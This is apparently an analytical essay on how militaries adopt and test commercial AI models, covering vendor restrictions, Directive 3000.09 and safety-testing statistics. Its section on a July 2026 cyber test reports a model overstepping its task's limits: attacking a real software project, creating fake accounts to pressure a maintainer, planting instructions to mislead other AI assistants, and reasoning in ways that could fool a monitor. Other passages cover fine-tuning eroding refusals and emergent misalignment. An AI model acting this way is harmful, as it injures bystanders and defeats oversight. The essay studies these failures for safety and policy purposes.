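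The government could reconcile these requirements in at least two ways. It could adapt models itself, or vendors could keep training them and the government could approve each version before use. Approval would have to be fast, because the memorandum also tells agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Testing each version thoroughly would make that gap harder to close.

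Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. If vendors can't see how the military uses a model or intervene when something goes wrong, agencies have to do both themselves. The memorandum therefore gives agencies more work as well as more authority, and it calls on them to research steerability and controllability.

The memorandum bars national security agencies from "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This ban overlaps with one of Anthropic's limits but doesn't replace it, because Amodei's complaint was that existing law permits too much. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a comment from a privacy group, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting those liberties, but it states that it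 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A person who wanted to challenge surveillance in court would have to rely on some other law.

### Who should decide what the military may do with a model?

Hegseth's central argument was that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes the argument more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can dismiss a vendor's chief executive. A vendor also knows little about the operations its rules affect. And if each vendor had its own list of forbidden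 uses, a commander would have to know which model was behind each tool before giving an order.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. A government that can buy elsewhere doesn't need to override a vendor's terms to keep its authority. Thayer's argument is strongest when a quick change isn't possible, for example when many contractors have built a model into their own products. The Department told Judge Lin that its ordinary purchasing powers couldn't deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She replied that existing rules appeared to cover this and that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned the problem. Either way, the argument supports removing Claude from military systems much better than it supports the ban on unrelated business.

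Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the Department that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess how it runs operations. Chip makers similarly publish temperature limits for their products. A model's maker has watched it fail in training and testing, whereas an officer may only have seen it handle paperwork well.

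A vendor that knows where its product fails has good reason to warn the buyer, but that knowledge doesn't by itself justify a veto. The Department could do its own assessment of the model and take responsibility for the result, as integrators do when they uprate a chip. It also knows more than Anthropic about its weapons and the conditions they work in. Anthropic could reply that the people a faulty weapon might kill have not agreed to the risk, and that no seller has to supply a product for a use it thinks is reckless. Both points are fair, but they concern responsibility and conscience more than technical knowledge. The argument from knowledge also applies better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance, where Anthropic's deeper objection would remain even if Claude worked perfectly.

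Jessica Tillipman, who doubted that contract remedies would come in time to prevent misuse, thinks contracts are the wrong tool for setting these limits and that Congress should legislate. The events of 2026 support this view. Anthropic's restrictions applied only to Anthropic's models, so the Department could avoid them by using another company's. OpenAI negotiated different terms, and the public has seen only parts of them. The parties to a contract can change it without telling the people it protects, and an American whose data ends up in a surveillance system usually can't enforce an agreement between the Department and a software company. An open-weight model may come with no negotiated contract.

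A statute could cover every model and every vendor, and would remain in force when the Department changed suppliers. It would ease the problem Henderson described, because no company would have to risk its business to keep a restriction that applied to everyone. It would also meet Thayer's concern about accountability, since elected representatives would have set the limit. Under an "any lawful use" clause, any new legal limit would automatically apply to the military's use of the models it has bought.

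The main objection is that Congress may not act, or may act too slowly. Agencies can also take years to implement a law, as the Department did with the one on counterfeit parts. Legislators would have to define "mass surveillance" and decide how much human control a weapon needs, and they might allow more than Anthropic would. That outcome would be consistent with the proposal, because a democratic decision can go against a vendor. Delay is a more serious problem, because until Congress acts, the limits depend on existing law as the executive interprets it and on whatever terms a vendor can persuade the Department to accept.

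## Do safeguards trained into a model survive adaptation and integration?

A vendor that can't keep a restriction in its contract may try to train it into the model instead. A trained safeguard goes wherever the model goes, including onto a classified network the vendor can't see. But a military customer may train the model further on a smaller set of data for a particular job (fine-tuning), and an integrator may connect it to databases, software and other tools.

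Developers can keep certain knowledge out of a model, train it to refuse requests on certain subjects, or give it general dispositions such as honesty and staying within its instructions. A search tool can supply knowledge the developer left out, and fine-tuning is the main threat to refusals. Dispositions are the hardest to test, and they matter most when a model works for hours without supervision.

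### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Further training can weaken a model's refusals, even when nobody intends it to. Researchers usually measure this by giving the model a fixed set of harmful requests and having a second model judge the answers:

attack success rate = unsafe answers ÷ harmful requests

A well-trained model starts close to zero on this measure, which *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses to study fine-tuning on data that contains neither harmful material nor examples of refusal. An office that fine-tuned a model on its own logistics reports would probably be using such data.

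Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, lost a substantial part of their safety after training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. The loss was smaller than when models were trained on harmful data.

Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights, and only some of them refused less than before. Even after refusals had weakened, a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. So the models seem to still recognise harmful requests but stop acting on that recognition. *When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes a compatible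 explanation, in which fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns recognition into refusal. Roh and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in audio models but asserted that in text models fine-tuning overwrites the recognition too. The results from the 138 models are fairly strong evidence against that claim.

If recognition survives, the damage may be repairable, and an integrator who can inspect the model's internal activity might use the surviving signal as an alarm. Some fine-tuning methods protect refusals, but they can make the model somewhat less capable. The method in *RefusalGuard* preserved safety much better in the maths tests. In a harder test, another small model learned from harmful data, and its accuracy on the maths problems was 63.5% with this method, against 72.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

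All these models are small, and anyone can download models like them, so the results apply most directly to an open-weight model that a military runs and adapts itself. A vendor that fine-tunes its own model for a government customer can add examples of refusals to the training data and test the result before delivery. But the vendor, and any integrator who fine-tunes the model later, must know that these steps are needed.

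### Knowledge the model never had

Some researchers have tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of models from the start, so that the models can't reveal it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

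The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, a program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, it removed any document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In another version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the models trained on filtered data did about as well on tests of general knowledge as one trained on unfiltered data.

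The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers could consistently undo earlier protections, added after the main training, within several hundred steps.

Ordinary fine-tuning showed a similar difference. When the team trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, the filtered ones gained no dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking, the comparison method, disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, and it quickly stopped working. This is probably because circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model would have to learn it.

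The main weakness appears when someone connects the model to a source of information. Filtered models answered the biology questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, much as a search tool would. Circuit breaking helped in this case, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood both further training and supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for dangerous text doesn't need a model to find it. A military integrator may still have reason to worry, because its databases can hold material that isn't on the public internet. An integrator who connects such a database to a model trained on filtered data takes over part of the developer's job of keeping dangerous text from the model, perhaps without knowing that the developer had filtered anything.

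This weakness could be useful to a government. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a vendor could connect a filtered model to a specialised database only for trusted users. Biologists at an agency like the CDC, where commercial Claude refused some prompts, could then get the missing knowledge without a separately trained model. The safeguard would move from the weights to the access controls, which are easier to inspect and change.

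It isn't clear how far the result extends. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on a public test of hazardous biology, so none of its models was close to the strongest models of the time. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering also worked in open-weight models of proteins, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Filtering is also only suitable for knowledge a developer can separate from the rest, such as knowledge about viruses. It isn't suitable for preventing dishonesty, because no set of documents contains everything a model would need to be dishonest.

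### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves beyond the task it was trained on. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some questions badly and others normally. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, and found no strong example. However, a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Integrators might eventually use this to decide which behaviour to test most carefully.

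The risk to a military model depends on its training data. Maintenance records probably don't resemble misconduct, but examples of deceiving an enemy or writing attack software might, even though both can be lawful military work. It isn't known whether a model trained on examples of deception would deceive only the enemy or also become somewhat less honest with its own users. A test limited to the new task could easily miss this loss of honesty, because the model might do that task very well.

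### The July 2026 security test

A disposition can also fail without any fine-tuning. In July 2026, as part of measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

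The most serious incident was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change. The model also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. The Record adds that real developers received phishing emails. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

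AISI's own choices contributed to the models' behaviour. According to Cyber Daily, it had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It also hadn't told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In effect, AISI had relied on the models' training to supply a limit that nobody had written down, and any integrator might do the same.

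Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's work so far into a summary, and the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model would usually say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

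The explicit order worked far better than the evidence, which suggests that integrators should write down limits even when they seem obvious. But 3 in 25 is still a high rate of disobedience. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally appear in the user's or operator's instructions, not in a summary of earlier work, and it might work better there.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Tests that question a model about its limits can therefore give a false picture of what it will do several hours into a difficult task. The Department's testers use prompts that imitate real work, which is better, but short prompts could still miss a fault that appears only when an agent runs out of permitted options.

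Mythos 5 also gave poor arguments for continuing. In one case, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found in models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think training that favours finishing tasks may cause it, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

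Faulty reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. A model and its monitor can thus fail for the same reason, much as a shared flaw can defeat two layers of encryption. In AISI's case, the first warning came from outside the model. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

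### How common is the behaviour?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a permitted target and a tempting route through someone else's software. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
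|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same disposition might therefore attack more often, and an integrator could create the same problem by giving a model better tools.

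Earlier tests hadn't predicted these results. Before the incident, Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted delivery more than seven times as often, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its work and might otherwise have made more attempts. Both findings can be true, since a model may behave well across a broad set of tests and badly in one kind of difficult task.

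The newer Anthropic models are the best evidence that training can fix the problem. Mythos 5.1 almost never attempted delivery, and Opus 5.5 never did. But these models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would last when a model believes its work is real. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain. In 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on a real network.

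The researchers designed these scenarios to tempt the agent, so a military can't use the figures to estimate how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work. But the figures show that alignment training can't be the only barrier between a capable agent and a live network. AISI (2026) now says a test environment must prevent harm even if the models in it don't behave as expected, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

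Restrictions on a model's environment can also fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. The models weren't meant to have internet access, but a third party had misconfigured the test environment. A well-behaved model would have limited the damage from that mistake, just as a closed network would have limited the damage from Mythos 5.

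### When protection and function share the same weights

Older commercial products had protections, such as the deliberate GPS error and DJI's no-fly zones, that someone could usually remove without changing what else the products did. An engineer could compare a product with and without its protection and be fairly sure what had changed.

Training an AI model on school maths can weaken its refusals. Training that makes a model more willing to discuss weapons might likewise affect whether it reports its mistakes or respects the limits of a task. A model's knowledge and behaviours are partly separable, since O'Brien and colleagues removed one body of knowledge with little effect on the rest, and refusals may depend on a mechanism that researchers can locate and repair. But an integrator can't assume that changing one behaviour has left the others unchanged.

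A government variant such as Claude Gov is the product of such changes, so results for commercial Claude may not apply to it. AISI's incident may be relevant to government users because the test ran without the cyber safeguards that the public gets, and Claude Gov, which agencies may use for offensive cyber operations, also lacks a monitor that can intervene. This does not show that Claude Gov would attack a bystander's software. Its training may make it more or less careful than Mythos 5.

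Most of the missing evidence is comparisons of a model before and after it is adapted or integrated. Järviniemi and colleagues could compare eight models because they ran them all through the same scenarios and could read their full reasoning. A similar study could test a government variant alongside the commercial model it came from, then retest the variant after an integrator fine-tuned it and again after the integrator connected it to military tools. This would separate the effects of each change. The study should include long tasks with no permitted solution, because Mythos 5 failed under those conditions.

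It would also need a large number of runs. Suppose a variant attempts a forbidden attack in 0.3% of tempting situations, as Mythos 5.1 did. The chance that 100 independent runs would reveal nothing is

0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so a tester would see a perfect record about three times in four. If the military's agents then met 10,000 such situations, they would attempt about 30 attacks. The Department may already run tests of this kind in secret, which would help its own officials. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, or whether a variant that refuses less has changed in other ways too.

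## Who must show that an integrated military AI system is safe?

Comparing a model before and after each stage of integration takes time and money, so few programme offices will do it unless a rule requires it. For weapons, the main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Department first issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023.

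The directive puts the burden of proof on the Department rather than vendors. The military service that develops or buys a weapon must test it, whichever purchasing route it used. Other officials set the test standards, and lawyers check that the weapon complies with the law of war. By contrast, the Navy holds the equipment manufacturer responsible for chips used beyond their ratings.

### What the directive requires

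The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon's category depends partly on how a military uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. The head of Anduril, which makes them, said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

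Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or request the operator's input. Their controls must also give trained operators clear feedback on what the system is doing, which the McCain's steering console probably did not do well enough to meet this requirement.

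Designers must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Department official cited the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe what the military does, but the directive doesn't require it, since it explains how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets. This matters for OpenAI's contract because its published terms on autonomous weapons apply only where law or policy requires human control.

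Three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. One of the three at the first stage is the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held while negotiating with Anthropic. The main exemptions are for some non-lethal weapons and for supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle by attacking equipment, not people. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, but they still need testing.

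An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets take it outside the original approval. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, part of the U.S. Congress' annual defence law, deals with notification of these waivers.

### Where decision-support software falls

The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to systems that aren't weapon systems. The first exclusion would cover a military version of the agent that attacked a real software project in AISI's July test. The second probably covers software that only advises people. The directive's examples of semi-autonomous functions include identifying possible targets and pointing them out to operators. This makes the boundary awkward, because software that does this inside a weapon has to meet the directive's requirements, but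 the same software on a separate screen may not have to.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should cover the software that chooses targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. It notes that in March 2026 the Department gave formal programme status to Palantir's Maven, which some military users rely on to access Claude, and in effect made Maven the foundation of its plans for joint command.

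CSIS describes the scope of its proposal in two different ways. Its definition covers any agent that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, which still excludes a tool whose recommendations a person must approve. But CSIS also wants to include any agent whose actions can lead to a death, which would cover the recommendation tool and perhaps a program that summarises intelligence. Three senior officials couldn't review every such program. It would be more practical to require testing without a senior review, as the directive already does for semi-autonomous weapons.

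It is also unclear what it means for an operator to select a target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. An integrator would need an answer before writing the software, because otherwise a tester couldn't tell whether the swarm had behaved correctly.

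### The 2026 update and the new test methods

In NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Department to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. The Department doesn't seem to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time to study the risks to American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations. He also pointed out that an accident could lead other countries to restrict US access to bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Such an incident would be both an accident and an attack, which testers usually look for separately.

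The memorandum also gave the Secretary, working through the director of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI used in national security. The same deadline applied to a joint strategy on AI risk and baseline security practices. Officials were also to plan a test range for AI, if Congress provided the money.

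Standard test methods would make results easier to compare, but they need to allow each system to be tested for its own job. Ivanti's VPN got its certificate although nobody had tested it as a VPN. Giving every model the same set of questions, whatever its job, could repeat that mistake. A standard method could instead specify how every programme should measure errors in realistic conditions.

The memorandum's definition of robustness is especially demanding because it includes maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Chip makers guarantee nothing outside those conditions, and a model's vendor may have no evidence of how the model performs there, so someone on the military side will have to produce that evidence.

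The Department wants to field autonomous systems quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, under a one-year project to bring scattered programmes together. New testing methods will have to be ready soon to influence what the command buys.

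### The case against general-purpose models

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that governments are adopting general-purpose models for military work on the wrong kind of evidence. Khlaaf also criticised the request for "minimal refusal rates". Their argument has five main steps:

1. Engineers can judge safety only for a particular use. A safety case, the traditional document for this, argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one setting. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, and a general-purpose model has no comparable definition of its job.
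2. Somebody has to decide first how much risk is acceptable. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI companies instead make claims such as that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", with no number attached. In effect, they then decide how many deaths are acceptable, which in a democracy is a decision for elected representatives and regulators.
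3. Vendors' tests measure the wrong things. Benchmarks measure general skill, and AI red-teaming looks for harmful answers without a particular setting in mind. Defence testers need to know whether a system meets its specification and does its job in the field without unacceptable risk.
4. Military models aren't separate enough from commercial ones. An attacker who tampers with a commercial model's data or weights might affect the military systems built on it.
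5. Training a model for general tasks adds to the ways it can fail, and testers have to allow for all of them.

The last two steps imply that a model built for a single military job would be safer. Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, had similar concerns about commercial models and said they were "not recommended for operational use cases".

The first step is the most convincing, and the Department's own documents support it. Its ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work in the Department's AI office, likewise define assurance as confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope".

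A system can have a defined use even when the model inside it is general-purpose. If the model may only summarise reports in one language for one office, testers can describe its job. An integrator who enforces those limits can write a safety case without showing that the model is safe for everything else. This is consistent with Nancy Leveson's argument that safety is a property of systems.

The argument for purpose-built models is less certain. A narrow model can fail at fewer tasks, but an attacker can tamper with its training data too, and fewer people will use it and report its faults. Khlaaf and Myers West also question how well AI works in military settings. There is less reason for that doubt now, because models have improved so much since 2025, but a more capable model still needs a defined use and evidence that it is suitable for that use.

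### How many tests would a safety claim need?

Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels as an example of a proper threshold. These levels limit how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. Level 1, the least strict, allows failure in up to 10% of those cases, and level 4 in up to 0.01%.

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p need enough clean tests to bring this chance down to 5%. For small values of p, that works out at about n = 3/p:

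| Level | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

After even one failure, the testers need to run more tests. The test cases must also resemble real use, or the confidence applies to the wrong conditions. Engineers of ordinary critical software can analyse the code as well as test it, but such analysis helps much less with a model. An integrator who can't run 30,000 realistic tests can give the model a less critical job or add an independent check, so that the system can tolerate a higher failure rate from the model.

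Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold, because models fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Comparing a summarising tool with a person is still useful, since the alternative is a tired analyst who also leaves things out. Even if their error rates are equal, though, officers may know what a tired analyst tends to miss but not what the model tends to miss.

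### Buying the model and owning the rest

The opposing view is that the military should buy the best commercial models and concentrate on what surrounds them. The June memorandum roughly follows this view, telling agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI but letting them customise or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. CSIS argues that the military must own the software that directs its drones, but only the private sector can build it. The history of chips supports buying commercially, because the Department kept a secure chip supplier and fell behind on the newest technology.

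The Department has a lot of money for such work. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) reports that it requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025 and had a $13.4 billion portfolio for AI and autonomy in 2026. CSIS cites a 2027 request of roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had started with $225 million. The 2026 figure includes autonomy while the 2025 figure covers only AI, so AI spending alone grew less than the two figures suggest. Much of the money is for drones and vessels, so these totals don't show what the Department could spend on training its own model. Even with enough money, it would have to compete with commercial developers for engineers and keep paying for new versions.

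*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a military might keep control while using vendors' models. The military would own the layer that sends tasks to models, applies restrictions, records what happens and asks people for approval. It could keep a model at one version, return to an earlier one, or replace a vendor. This would also reduce the risk of a vendor cutting off service. Wei and Shu haven't tested this conceptual proposal in a working system.

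A military that wants to be able to switch vendors in an emergency has to test the substitute model beforehand and keep testing it as both models change, because two models can produce answers in the same format and still make quite different mistakes. Two chips with the same data sheet can likewise behave differently outside their rated range. Buying access to a model therefore saves the military the cost of training one, but not most of the cost of proving that the system works.

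Building a narrow model makes more sense where a commercial one can't run or where the job is simple and critical. Lugo and Davis expect forward positions, spacecraft and embedded systems to need specialised AI that runs on their own hardware. For office work in many languages, a commercial model is probably the better choice, but difficulties arise when somebody moves it to the field.

### From summarising reports to choosing targets

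Suppose analysts use a general-purpose model to summarise intelligence reports. It sometimes drops a caveat, so that "the vehicles may belong to the militia" becomes "the militia's vehicles". The analysts have the original reports open and usually notice. The model stays the same, but an integrator then feeds its summaries, along with radar and camera data, into a tool that recommends targets to officers at a forward post.

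A hypothetical example shows why the evidence from the office isn't enough. Suppose the model writes 1,000 summaries a week and drops an important caveat from 0.5% of them, or five a week. Analysts who catch 90% of these errors miss one every two weeks. Officers with two minutes to decide might catch only 40% and miss three a week, six times as many. Each error the officers miss could contribute to an attack on the wrong people, while one missed by an analyst might lead to a poor briefing. Under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E, the more severe outcome would call for more testing.

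Some of the earlier evidence is still useful:

| Earlier evidence | What carries over | What the integrator must test |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on general summarising tests | A reason to consider the model | Lost caveats and omissions in real military reports |
| Faults found in red-teaming | The faults, until someone shows that they are fixed | False text that an enemy plants in messages it expects the US to intercept |
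| Refusal tests | Results for the same version and similar requests | Refusals with the integrator's own instructions and tools |
| Cloud security authorisation | Very little, if the model now runs on a computer at the post | Security of the new installation |
| Analysts' experience with the summaries | Typical errors in familiar kinds of report | Whether officers who are short of time notice errors |

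Faults found in a vendor's tests are more likely to apply to the integrated system than good results are. If a vendor has found that its model confuses similar place names, the integrator should expect the same in the targeting tool. Passing the vendor's tests gives little evidence of how the model will behave in conditions they didn't cover.

The integrator also has to test the parts together. Kapusta and colleagues describe a penetration test that checks only for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. A robot could pass both reviews and still move dangerously when an enemy feeds its sensors misleading data. In the targeting tool, a wrong summary might lead an officer to misread a blurred image, and separate tests of the summaries and the image software would miss this.

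The tool's legal treatment depends on a design choice that might change the software only slightly. If an officer selects each target, the tool is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. If the integrator lets a weapon act on the tool's selection without further human action, the result is an autonomous weapon, which needs both approvals unless an exemption applies.

A programme office building such a tool would find only partial guidance. Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, traced an imaginary AI targeting programme through the Department's rules for buying software and compared it with a conventional flight-planning program. The rules gave consistent support on cybersecurity and on building the software in modules. They gave weaker guidance or none on the quality of training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and handling a decline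 in performance. For example, they would help an office protect its training data but didn't specify how accurate the labels must be. The study examined documents and depended on the researchers' judgement, so it can't show how competent offices cope in practice, but it suggests that offices will cope in different ways.

### Testing again after each update

A new version of the model might write shorter summaries that most users prefer, and drop more caveats as a result. Its average score could rise while the targeting tool became more dangerous. The integrator would need to:

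- keep the old version ready, so that the unit can go back to it;
- give both versions the same reports, including every case that caused trouble before;
- add new reports, in case the vendor has trained the model on the old ones;
- repeat the trial with officers if the summaries look different, because a new style may hide errors they had learned to spot.

The directive already requires weapons to be tested after later changes, using automated tools where feasible, to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It has no such rule for a targeting aid that doesn't count as part of a weapon.

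Retesting every new version could be a lot of work. If the integrator needs 3,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1%, and the vendor releases a new version every month, the integrator would have to run 36,000 tests a year. A computer can run them, but someone who understands the reports has to decide which caveats matter. The military could skip some versions, though the memorandum's goal of giving staff the newest models makes that harder. A sensible compromise would be to update the office summariser with each release but keep the targeting tool on a tested version.

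Retesting can also be necessary when the model stays the same. Kapusta and colleagues recommend checking again periodically and after significant events, because the conditions in which the model is used change too. If the enemy starts using different vehicles or codewords, earlier tests may no longer apply.

### What can outsiders check?

The Department tells the public very little about how it applies its rules. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the Department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of a targeting tool's weaknesses would help an enemy. Under the White House memorandum, even the new test methods need to be published only "where appropriate".

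The Department could still safely disclose what a system is for, whether independent testers examined it, and whether they repeated the tests after the last update. Kapusta and colleagues want testers, operators and senior decision-makers to be able to see the evidence behind each claim. Congressional committees could see the same evidence in private, including for tools outside the directive.

Congress has paid more attention to who makes the final decision. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A requirement like Kelly's would make it clearer who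 is responsible for a strike, but it would not ensure that the officer had accurate information or could judge what they were approving, which some of Microsoft's digital escorts could not do.
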